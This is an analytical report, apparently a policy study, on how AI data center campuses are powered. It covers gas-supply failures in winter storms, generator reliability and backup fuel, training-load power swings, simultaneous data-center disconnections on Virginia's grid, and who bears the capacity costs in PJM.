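Uri did the most harm, although Elliott disabled more generation. In Texas more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and estimates of the deaths run from over 200 to over 800, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). Elliott's losses were spread over most of the eastern United States and came to 13% of the generation expected there that winter. (That report gives 65,622 MW for Uri, but NERC has since used the lower figure in the table.)

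Fuel was not the largest cause of generator failures in either storm. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) ranked freezing first in its preliminary findings, especially frozen instruments and iced wind turbine blades. In Elliott, 1,702 generating units failed at least once, and Power Magazine counts 825 of them as gas-fired. FERC found that nearly 80% of the units failed at temperatures above their documented minimum, so a cold rating on a data sheet is poor evidence that a unit will run in the cold. Records of the same model running through a cold week are better evidence.

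However, the gas system failed badly during Winter Storm Elliott. Gas production fell by 16% overall and by 23 to 54% in the main Appalachian shale formations, according to Energy Central.

Winter Storm Fern is the most useful case for judging a new project because it came after five years of reforms. On January 25, *Power plant outages surge in Eastern US amid restricted gas supplies* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported nearly 21 GW of outages in PJM and pointed to constricted gas deliveries. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis for PJM's market monitor, later found that fuel problems accounted for only about 1,600 MW of outages at the storm's peak, compared with 9,500 MW in Winter Storm Elliott. Outages from equipment problems reached 18,000 MW, down from 28,000 MW in Elliott. Romero Luna attributes a significant part of the remaining fuel losses to restrictions by local distributors,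 and PJM counts 1,500 MW of gas-only plants whose supply distributors interrupted over the whole storm. One pipeline declared force majeure after losing a compressor station, but no PJM plant lost gas as a result.

Wells also did better than in Elliott, with Appalachian production falling by about 5% rather than about 30%. PJM puts the national fall at 9%, mostly in Texas, while Power Magazine puts it at 13%. The Texas losses matter for AI campuses because Thomas finds that five states hold 83% of the planned on-site capacity, with Texas far ahead, partly because of its gas fields. A campus beside the wells needs less pipeline, but a freeze can stop the wells and strain the campus's machines at the same time.

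Some of the improvement came from precautions that a private campus could not take. Romero Luna credits PJM's practice of ordering plants to start early. Average output from oil-fired plants was nearly six times its 2025 level, which left more gas for everyone else. For several days, all gas-fired generation in New England relied on liquefied gas deliveries. The weather was also milder than forecast. FERC and NERC praised the system's performance in September 2026, but NERC's head, Jim Robb, said that several problems had brought it "close to the edge". *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC has since warned about pipeline limits in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England this winter.

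NERC's cold-weather standard will require grid generators that enter service from October 2027 to be able to run at their site's extreme winter temperature from their first day. The site has been colder than that temperature for only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000. The standard covers plants on the interconnected grid, so it probably doesn't apply to an islanded plant, but a state could make the same test a condition of siting approval. Freeze protection for gas wells and pipelines is still voluntary in most of North America.

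### The machines

A simple-cycle turbine burns gas and lets the hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets much more electricity from the same fuel. Aeroderivative turbines are aircraft engines adapted for ground use, and reciprocating engines use pistons, like a truck's. The table gives typical figures for each type. Efficiency is the share of the gas's energy, as suppliers bill it, that becomes electricity.

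| Type | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Start from cold | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle | 300 to 800 MW | 50–57% | Several hours | Long planned shutdowns, years apart |
| Large simple-cycle turbine | 50 to 400 MW | 33–39% | 10 to 30 minutes | Frequent starts bring overhauls forward |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 25 to 115 MW | 33–39% | 5 to 10 minutes | Crews can swap the engine in days |
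| Reciprocating engine | 2 to 20 MW | 38–45% | 2 to 10 minutes | Frequent oil, filter and spark plug changes |
| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW, in large groups | 48–58% when new | Many hours | Cell stacks need replacing after about five years |
| Truck-mounted turbine | 5 to 35 MW | 28–35% | About 10 minutes | Often leased, with the owner doing repairs |

Combined-cycle plants are the usual choice for running day and night, but Thomas reports that the large turbines they need are mostly unavailable, so developers buy whatever they can get. Some have bought refurbished industrial turbines. One placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.

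At a gas price of $4.39 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), an 800 MW campus would spend about $160 million a year more on fuel with 30% efficient truck-mounted turbines than with a 55% efficient combined-cycle plant. At the rental prices given earlier, the campus would earn more than that in ten days.

The efficient plant's units are very large, and if one fails on an islanded campus, its replacement may take hours to start. Small engines avoid this problem but need constant maintenance. The Shackelford County campus in Texas has more than 500 of them. If each needs a routine service every 2,000 running hours, crews will carry out about six services a day. Fuel cells start too slowly to serve as standby, so their owners need to keep the spare ones running.

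### How many spares are enough

Suppose an 800 MW campus needs 32 generators of 25 MW, and each is available 95% of the time. With 36 installed, the campus runs short whenever five or more are out at once. If they break down independently, this happens 3.2% of the time, or about 280 hours a year. With 40 installed, nine or more must be out at once, which happens about one hour a year.

A four-day pipeline interruption every ten years would add an average of just under 10 hours of outage a year, and it would stop every generator, however many there are. Some Texans went without power for that long in 2021. The ten-year interval is an assumption, and it should be shorter for a campus with interruptible gas.

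| Generators installed | Hours short per year from breakdowns | Energy lost per year from breakdowns | Hours short per year including the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 283 | 9,400 MWh | 293 |
| 38 | 22 | 680 MWh | 32 |
| 40 | 1 | 34 MWh | 11 |

Counting hours of shortfall understates the pipeline's importance. With 36 generators, the campus lacks only 25 MW, or 3% of its load, in about three-quarters of the hours when it is short of power. A pipeline interruption cuts off all 800 MW. The average loss from interruptions is 7,680 MWh a year, which is close to the loss from breakdowns with 36 generators and more than 200 times the loss from breakdowns with 40.

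The last four spares may not be worth buying. Holbrook and colleagues price a plant serving 1 GW of IT power at $5 billion, which implies roughly $3 million per megawatt, or $300 million for four more generators. At rental prices, the computing those four save is worth $11 million to $13 million a year. A campus that can switch off a small part of its load without disturbing the rest could reasonably stop at 36.

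These results depend heavily on the assumption that each generator is available 95% of the time. At 90%, the campus with 36 generators is short of power for about 2,500 hours a year and the campus with 40 for about 136. Nationally, the energy unavailable from gas plants rose by 19.1 million MWh in 2025, according to *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026). Cold weather also reduces the availability of many generators at once. At the time of peak demand during Fern, 12% of gas capacity was out in PJM and 25% in the Southwest Power Pool, according to congressional testimony by Goggin (2026). Those figures include plants that lost their fuel, and grid plants are often older than a new campus's generators, but the figures are still a reason to ask for a separate winter calculation.

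A turbine's rated output normally assumes air at 59°F. On a very hot afternoon, the turbine may produce 10 to 20% less unless the plant cools the incoming air. If output falls by 12%, each 25 MW turbine delivers 22 MW and the campus needs 37 of them, so the campus with 36 would be short of power even with every turbine running. Developers should therefore use summer output to calculate how many spare turbines they need.

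### Backup for when the gas stops

When the pipeline fails, only another source of energy helps. Running the 800 MW campus for four days takes 76,800 MWh, and the table shows what each remedy would need to supply that much. The costs are rough, and the fuel volumes assume generators that are 36% efficient.

| Remedy | Amount needed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second pipeline | A line from a separate system | Several million dollars a mile |
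| Stored liquefied natural gas (LNG) | 9 million gallons | Low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Diesel for dual-fuel turbines | 5.3 million gallons | $16 million of fuel at $3 a gallon, plus tanks and conversion |
| Batteries | 76,800 MWh | $15 billion at $200 per kilowatt-hour |
| Firm grid service | 800 MW | About $97 million a year for capacity alone, at PJM's 2027–28 price |

A four-day stop would cost the campus about $100 million in lost rental income, or an average of $10 million a year if it happens once a decade. On that basis, diesel may pay for itself, LNG probably does not, and batteries would cost far too much for anything longer than a few hours. Batteries are better suited to covering the minutes until another generator starts. A government that depends on a particular campus could reasonably want more backup than the campus's owner would choose to buy.

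A second pipeline protects against a rupture or a failed compressor on the first. It adds little protection against a freeze at the gas field if both lines draw from that field, so the developer should be able to name the wells, processing plants and compressor stations that each line depends on.

LNG is natural gas cooled to about −260°F, which shrinks it to 1/600 of its volume. With LNG stored on site, the campus can run without the pipeline until the tank is empty. A tank truck carries around 10,000 gallons, so the campus would need about nine trucks an hour to run on deliveries alone.

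Dual-fuel turbines can burn either gas or diesel, and Oglethorpe Power's Talbot plant in Georgia is a good model. According to Power Magazine, the company filed plans to convert four turbines after recent cold snaps limited its gas supply. Two 1.6-million-gallon diesel tanks would let the plant run at full output for about 70 hours. It also needed 4 million gallons of purified water to inject when burning diesel, which reduces nitrogen oxide emissions. The permit limits each turbine to 450 hours a year on diesel, which is enough for a storm but not for a long pipeline repair. Reciprocating engines need a special dual-fuel version, and fuel cells built for gas cannot use diesel.

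Stored oil proved useful in early 2026. New York's grid operator estimates that oil supplied 28% of the state's electricity and gas 26% at the peak hour on February 7 (NYISO, 2026). ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) notes that some Texas plants now also keep extra fuel on site. But stored fuel can run out, so during Fern, PJM told operators of oil-fired turbines with 32 hours of fuel or less to save it for the coldest period, and plants totaling about 5 GW did so. A campus should count only the fuel in its tanks, because icy roads could stop deliveries in the same week.

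A grid connection covers more kinds of failure than any other remedy, but its value in a freeze depends on the type of service. Gas supplied 43% of PJM's electricity during Fern, so a gas shortage could affect the campus and the grid at the same time. Non-firm service is likely to fail in those hours. Firm service for the full 800 MW would solve the problem, if the campus could get it.

Four of the ten gas sites listed earlier have a grid connection or plan one: Colossus, Vantage's Virginia data center, Abilene and GW Ranch. It is much harder to find out how many campuses have a second pipeline or stored fuel, because trackers such as Cleanview's mostly cover generators. A regulator would have to ask for the gas contracts and the tank sizes.

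### Gas prices, and how long the plant stays

Ordinary changes in gas prices matter little to an AI company. At 36% efficiency, the 800 MW campus uses about 67 million MMBtu a year. In November, FERC (2025) reported winter futures of $4.39 per MMBtu at Henry Hub, the national benchmark, 26% above the previous winter's price. If an increase of that size lasted all year, it would cost the campus about $60 million, less than 1% of its rental income. A long-term rise is still possible, since FERC expected gas exports to keep growing.

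During Storm Fern, gas prices at many eastern trading points went well over $100 per MMBtu, and prices in New York and New England approached $300. At $100, the campus would pay about $18 million a day for gas, against rental income of $22 million to $26 million. At $300, the gas would cost $55 million a day, and a campus buying at the daily price would lose money by running. A fixed-price contract removes that risk, but if it allows resale, it also gives the owner a reason to pause its computers and sell the gas. Resale might help a region short of gas, and officials should know before winter whether the contract allows it. Dual-fuel turbines are a partial hedge, because gas cost more than oil for most of the storm.

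Contracts are a better guide than announcements to whether a gas plant is meant to be permanent or to run only until the campus connects to the grid. Leased truck-mounted turbines can leave within weeks, and their owners will want to use them elsewhere. A purchased plant costing billions of dollars, with a long pipeline contract and a permanent air permit, will probably stay. One campus can use both kinds, as xAI's Colossus 2 does.

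If a plant stays as backup when the campus joins the grid, its gas contract needs to be checked again. Firm transport costs the same whether the plant runs all year or for one week, so the owner will be tempted to switch to interruptible service. Romero Luna points out that PJM's rules have allowed plants to sell capacity with only interruptible gas, or with fuel for just 24 hours. A backup plant on those terms would work on most days but could fail in the cold week when the grid most needed the campus to supply itself.

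## Testing how a training load and its power plant affect each other

A campus with enough spare generators and fuel can still lose power because of its own computers. A large training job can make the campus's power draw jump up and down many times a minute, which can destabilize a small power plant and wear out its machines. Problems in the power supply can also affect the load. Brief faults on the grid have made dozens of data centers disconnect at once, leaving the grid with far more generation than it needed.

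### Why thousands of chips pause together

A training job splits each batch of data among tens of thousands of chips. Each chip works out from its own share how the model should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and none can start the next batch until the exchange is finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains that chips run close to full power while they calculate and can fall close to idle power while they communicate. Because the chips all pause together, the job's total demand can rise and fall with each batch, unlike a city's demand, which is fairly smooth because residents switch things on and off at different times.

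NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip, cuts its power by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). The whole campus's power swings by a smaller percentage, because the chips use only a little over half of a server's power and the cooling keeps running. A 1,000 MW campus has roughly 700 MW of IT power, so if one job used every chip and nothing smoothed the load, the swing would be about 300 MW. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the power variation in a real training job was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or from one swing every five seconds to three every second.

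Serving users does not create power fluctuations like those from training, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A campus that switches from serving users to training can therefore become much harder to supply, even if it draws no more power.

### What repeated swings do to the machines

Even small power swings can damage equipment if they match one of its natural frequencies, because each swing then adds to the oscillation. Choukse and colleagues describe three frequency ranges in which this can happen.

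| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of the grid, against each other |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants |
| 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Parts of a single turbine and generator, twisting the shaft between them |

The measured swings fall mostly in the first two ranges. The second matters most for a dedicated plant, which usually has several generators side by side. Choukse and colleagues also describe the measured frequencies as close to those of turbine shafts, but in the ranges they give, shaft twisting starts at 7 Hz. Training could still reach that range, because a swing with sharp edges contains weaker components at multiples of its main frequency. A 2.6 Hz swing, for example, can have a component at 7.8 Hz.

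The evidence on shafts comes from simulations. *A Dynamic Phasor Framework for Analysis of Subsynchronous Oscillations in Multi-Machine Systems* (2026) modeled AI loads whose power draw swung at 7.83 Hz, a natural frequency of a turbine shaft, and found that even a small change in frequency could greatly reduce the stress on the shaft. Relying on avoiding that frequency would be risky, though, because the frequency of a training job's power swings can shift as its software changes. *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) warns that small, repeated twists can add up to fatigue damage.

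Engineers can calculate a safe limit on swings in a campus's power demand in advance. In *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) start with the variation each generator can tolerate, then estimate how much of the campus's swing would reach it. A developer building beside a steam or gas turbine should be able to produce such a calculation.

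The slower oscillations have also occurred on a real grid. In January 2019, a faulty gas plant in Florida set off swings of about 200 MW, which stopped only when the plant went offline. They caused no serious disruption, but a gigawatt campus that doesn't smooth its power demand could produce larger ones.

### Why a small system has more trouble

A small system has little inertia to slow a change in frequency. When demand jumps, and before any controls respond, the frequency falls at a rate of

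60 × P ÷ (2 × H × S) Hz per second,

where P is the sudden increase in demand, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored spinning energy could supply their full output. With H at 3 seconds, a 100 MW jump makes the frequency of a 1,200 MW island fall by 0.83 Hz per second. On a grid with 100,000 MW running, about PJM's demand on a summer morning, the rate is 0.01 Hz per second.

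Simulations show a similar contrast. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) simulated seven 50 MW AI data centers on a model of a large grid and found that they moved the frequency of the worst-affected generator by only 0.015 Hz. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) modeled a 2.5 MW diesel generator running alone. Depending on its design and settings, the generator could take a single jump in load of only 8 to 15% of its rating before the frequency moved too far or too fast.

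When a pause was followed by a restart, the limit fell to between 5 and 11% of the generator's rating, because the generator was still reacting to the first change when the second arrived. Changes had to be about two seconds apart for the generator to respond to each one separately, and training swings often come faster than that. If the same percentages applied to a 1,200 MW island, it could tolerate a pause and restart of about 65 to 135 MW, well below the 300 MW swing estimated above. A fleet of turbines would behave differently from one diesel engine, so the developer needs a simulation of the actual plant.

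A crash is another danger, because a training job may stop entirely when one part of it fails. On an islanded campus, a software fault could therefore remove hundreds of megawatts of demand at once. The generators would speed up, and if their controls could not cut the fuel fast enough, they would trip and black out the campus.

Batteries can prevent this. In simulations for *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) found that on-site gas generation could reliably supply an AI campus when combined with batteries connected through grid-forming inverters. Grid-forming inverters are electronic converters that set the voltage and frequency themselves instead of following the grid's.

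### Dummy work, chip settings and batteries

The simplest way to smooth the load is to give the chips pointless calculations during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues' version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%, but it had to monitor the chips every millisecond, and a fault in the dummy work could crash the real job. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a version that runs all the time and backs off when it detects that the chip is busy. It can draw nearly 800 watts per chip and slows training by less than 3%. On a large training cluster, it eliminated the power swings.

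Some newer NVIDIA chips have built-in power smoothing. The operator sets a minimum power level and limits how fast the power can rise or fall. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, this used 10.5% more energy. The chips' power still varied by at least 20% of their rating, so the feature could not have met a utility's requirement that a 100 MW job vary by no more than 10 MW. Choukse and colleagues called the feature's expected lifespan reasonable. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use, and gives this as one reason the company chose a software method. Oracle's figure is safer for planning because several of Choukse's colleagues on the paper work for NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

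Batteries or capacitors in the server racks smooth the load without wasting energy or slowing training, by charging during the pauses and discharging during the calculations. Smoothing a 300 MW swing that repeats every five seconds takes only about 0.1 MWh of storage, but the equipment must deliver 150 MW and withstand constant cycling. Turning a sudden 300 MW drop into a steady ten-minute decline takes about 25 MWh. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend combining storage for the rapid swings with chip controls for starts and stops.

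For a 1,000 MW campus, a 3% slowdown would cost $300 million to $360 million a year at the rental prices given earlier. Using 10.5% more energy would cost at most about $115 million, even at the price of on-site gas power. An owner can therefore afford to spend heavily on storage. A developer that plans to run an island without storage or smoothing has probably not studied the problem.

### When data centers disconnect together

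At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The failure caused a short circuit, and automatic switches disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Utilities set these switches to reconnect a line because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* counts six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds but cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40% of normal.

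Data centers guard against such dips with uninterruptible power supplies, which immediately switch the computers to batteries or a flywheel. Most battery systems switch back once the voltage recovers. But some data centers also had controls that counted the dips. After three within about a minute, these controls moved the data center to its backup generators and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip in Virginia came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

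The grid lost a total of about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of it. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down.

Reports differ on how serious the danger was. The headline of Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* suggests a near-disaster, while NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. NERC's assessment is more convincing because it rests on the measurements. But NERC also warned that the risk could grow quickly as the number of data centers increases.

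On February 17, 2025, a line fault in Virginia again removed about 1,500 MW of load from the grid. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that roughly 40 data centers switched to backup power that day, compared with about 70 in the 2024 event.

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m. a wire pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. The switches again tried to reconnect the line, and 2,970 MW of data center load moved to backup power. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect.

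PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%, the largest such loss it has experienced. (The two waves add up to slightly more, perhaps because some load returned between them.) Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM cut generation and was back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within half an hour.

The second wave is the most worrying part, because one group of data centers disconnected as a result of another group disconnecting. A large grid can absorb the change in frequency, but voltage is a local problem.

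A campus beside a reactor could disturb the grid twice. If a 1,000 MW campus switched to backup, the grid would suddenly have 1,000 MW too much. If losing that load then made the 1,260 MW reactor trip, the grid would be 260 MW short.

### How NERC responded

NERC's review of the 2024 event concluded that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not of so much demand. It advised them to study how much load a fault could remove and to account for this when setting switches to reconnect a line. It also recommended agreements with large customers on how fast they could return to the grid, because a sudden return can be as disruptive as the loss.

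In September 2025 NERC issued an alert with recommendations on computational loads. The replies showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for them. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, only the third of that kind it has ever issued, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), the text of that alert, lists seven actions and explicitly covers campuses co-located with generation. For example, utilities should install fault recorders and, where possible, test a new data center at voltages 10% above and below normal. Grid planners should also require a new study when a site changes use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. The alert went to utilities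 and grid operators because data centers were not yet subject to NERC's standards. Recipients had to report their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

On July 16, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to write binding rules. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the first standards passed their final ballot in October. They would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, up from 20 MW and 60 kilovolts in NERC's spring draft. NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, and PJM separately filed its own, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

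NERC's first standards don't specify how deep and how long a voltage dip a data center must withstand without disconnecting, which is the most important requirement. PJM expects NERC to add this in 2027. An islanded campus would probably be exempt, as with NERC's cold-weather standard.

Until the missing rule exists, a regulator can ask directly for the relevant settings, including the voltage at which the campus switches to backup, whether it counts voltage dips, and how it returns to the grid. Changing these settings may fix much of the problem. PJM points out that wind and solar plants once disconnected during minor disturbances for a similar reason.

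### What an interruption costs

An idle hour costs a 1,000 MW campus about $1.1 million to $1.4 million, based on $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. A training job usually loses more time than the power cut lasts, because it restarts from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training, and repeats any work done since.

If the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 20 minutes to restart, an unexpected one-minute outage loses an average of 36 minutes: one for the outage, 15 for the lost work and 20 for the restart. That costs $0.7 million to $0.8 million. An hour-long outage loses 95 minutes and costs $1.8 million to $2.2 million, so the first minute accounts for more than a third of the total. Batteries that last a few minutes can prevent the loss from a short outage. In a longer one, they give the job time to save a checkpoint before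 it stops.

Saving more often reduces the lost work, but each save takes time. If a save pauses the job for C minutes and failures come every M minutes on average, the interval between saves that wastes the least time is √(2 × C × M). With a one-minute save and a failure every eight hours, the best interval is 31 minutes. That job already fails about 90 times a month, so one or two power interruptions would make little difference.

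A live service has no equivalent of a checkpoint. A paused training job finishes later, but a user who gets no answer may go elsewhere. The operator can send users' requests to another site only if that site has spare chips.

A pause may be harder on the power plant than on the training job. Stopping and restarting caused problems for the generator that Yang and colleagues modeled, so a campus that pauses on request should reduce and restore its load gradually.

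### Trials of cutting load on request

A campus can also reduce its power use without shutting down. In a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours while maintaining service quality, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. The software could pause or slow jobs that could wait, such as some training. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a similar demonstration in Britain with National Grid and the data center company Nebius, in which an AI site reduced its power use during peak demand while protecting priority work. NVIDIA took part in both projects and sells more chips if campuses connect sooner, so independent tests would be more persuasive.

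The Phoenix cluster drew well under 1 MW and ran a mixture of jobs. A campus devoted to one synchronized job has no lower-priority work to pause. It has to slow every chip by about the same amount, because the slowest chip limits the speed of the rest. The 100 MW-scale cluster has software that does this within seconds. In one test, engineers lowered the power limit on part of the cluster by 22% while a high-priority job was running, and the software cut the power of the lower-priority servers by about 7%. The trials are good evidence that AI computers can reduce their load on request, but a regulator should ask for a full-scale test before relying on a 25% cut from a whole campus.

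If such a cut worked on a 1,000 MW campus, it would free 250 MW for three hours and cost the owner at most about $1 million in lost computing. At more than $1,100 per megawatt-hour, that is far too expensive for everyday use but reasonable in a rare shortage. Waiting one more month for a grid connection costs the owner nearly as much as a thousand such cuts, so a company should readily accept occasional cuts in return for connecting sooner.

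## Working out who pays and who can block a project

A campus can raise electricity bills for people who never use it. In most of PJM's region, the price of generating capacity for 2027/28 is more than eleven times the price for 2024/25, and demand from data centers is a large part of the reason. Whether one more campus raises prices further depends mainly on whether it takes power from an existing plant or adds a new one. Opponents can challenge a campus's air permits and pipeline routes, or sue. In New Mexico, New Jersey and Mississippi they have won delays, a fine and early court rulings, but they have not yet stopped a campus.

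### How a shortage reaches everyone's bill

PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally up to three years ahead. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, then pays every selected plant the price of the last offer it accepted. A modest shortage therefore raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per MW-day in most of PJM | Total cost | Part the market monitor attributes to data centers |
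|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | About $325 (price cap) | About $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) gives a total of $63.6 billion for the last four auctions, nearly half of it related to data centers. The table's total and price for 2028/29 follow from that sum.

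At a capacity price of $333.44 per megawatt-day, a customer with 1,000 MW of firm demand pays about $122 million a year, compared with less than $11 million at the 2024/25 price. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the hour of peak demand pays about $365 a year, up from $32, if its supplier passes on the whole cost. Customers of a utility that owns its power plants avoid part of the increase because the utility also earns the higher price.

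The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, made its estimates by recalculating each auction without data centers. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, points out that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 came from forecast new demand. Customers are thus paying mostly for data centers that have not opened, some of which may never open. Sofi also warns against reading too much into the estimate. It largely holds the supply of power plants fixed, although more plants might have appeared if the market had grown differently, and a minimum price in the auction rules limits how far the calculated cost can fall.

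When the price is already at PJM's cap, another campus can't push it higher, so the shortage grows instead. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated the cap with PJM after prices jumped in 2025/26. The monitor estimates that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion without it. PJM bought 6.6 GW less for that year than its reliability target required. In July 2026 it secured 138,318 MW (PJM, 2026) for 2028/29, about 3,800 MW more than for the year before, but Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the gap widened. Other customers therefore bear both a financial cost and a higher risk of blackouts.

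Some analysts put most of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data to the on-site power business, so they have an interest in the answer. But PJM and data centers can both be responsible, because the auction rules determine how sharply the price responds to a shortage, and data centers account for much of the demand growth behind it. Better rules would lower the bill but would not supply more power for new campuses.

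### An existing reactor or a new gas plant

If a 1,000 MW campus buys all the output of an existing reactor, a 6.6 GW shortfall grows to at least 7.6 GW. If it builds its own gas plant instead, the shortfall stays roughly the same. The table compares both cases with having no campus.

| Who | Campus buys an existing reactor's output | Campus builds a new gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the plant | Gains about $80 million a year for every $10 per megawatt-hour above the market price | Earns a return on the new plant |
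| Owners of other plants | Gain if the capacity price is free to rise | See little change |
| Other customers | Lose 1,000 MW of supply | See little change, or gain if the plant can export in a shortage |
| The AI company | Gets a predictable price and a low-carbon claim | Starts sooner but pays more for power |
| The local utility | Earns delivery income if the power uses its lines | Earns little if the campus is islanded |
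| Neighbors | Get no new source of air pollution | Get air pollution and noise |
| Carbon dioxide | About 3 million tons a year, from plants elsewhere | About 3 to 4 million tons a year, on site |

A reactor emits no carbon dioxide, but when a company buys its output for a campus, the reactor's former customers still need power, and gas plants would probably supply most of it. The company can fairly describe its own contract as nuclear, but it can't also claim that the campus adds no emissions unless the contract keeps open a reactor that would have closed or pays for new output.

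When the price cap does not hold the price down, other customers could lose much more than the campus itself pays. With about 134,000 MW bought in the 2027/28 auction, each $10 rise in the price per megawatt-day costs customers about $490 million a year, four times what a 1,000 MW campus pays for its capacity.

Many deals combine existing output with new capacity. Google's contracts with Constellation cover 2,700 MW of existing output and 890 MW of uprates. If new data centers use all of that power, other customers lose about 2.7 GW of supply, not the full 3.6 GW. A regulator could ask every applicant for this calculation and the date the new supply starts.

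### Should campuses wait for new plants?

The market monitor wanted PJM to hold large campuses in a queue until it had the plants and lines to serve them. Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Maryland, Illinois, Delaware and Ohio supported the complaint that FERC rejected in March 2026. They argued that PJM's review of new connections is little more than a formality if PJM has no power to refuse them. RTO Insider quotes them as writing that PJM "can and must say 'no'" to undisciplined connections. Their case is strong as long as the shortage lasts, because their clients pay for growth that they did not ask for and cannot slow.

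Generators replied that the monitor had not shown PJM to be breaking any reliability standard. They also argue that high capacity prices give companies a reason to build plants, and that turning away customers would remove it. Constellation's chief executive has called existing plants the "bedrock" of data center supply (Howland 2026, *Existing power plants are 'bedrock' in supplying data centers*). Three auctions in a row have ended at the price cap and the shortage has grown, which seems to weaken the generators' argument. They can answer that a plant takes years to build and that investors discount a price that politicians hold down. Julia Hoos, an analyst at Aurora Energy, warned Howland of "an intervention doom loop".

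Shapiro took a position between the two. He agreed with the monitor that PJM has no way to pace the growth of demand but opposed "rationing" connections. He wanted PJM to add plants faster and to reward campuses that accept curtailment. New Jersey's utility regulator doubted that states could handle the problem alone, because a campus in one state affects prices and reliability in the others.

The utilities Exelon and AEP told FERC in 2024 that the Susquehanna arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in transmission costs onto other customers. FERC has since made campuses with such arrangements pay for some grid services. Utilities also earn a regulated return on the lines they build, so they have a reason to prefer customers who need lines.

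### Who pays if the demand never arrives

In March 2026 the largest AI companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the power they need and to cover the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. The pledge is voluntary, and a company can keep its promise on power by buying an existing reactor's output, which adds nothing to the supply.

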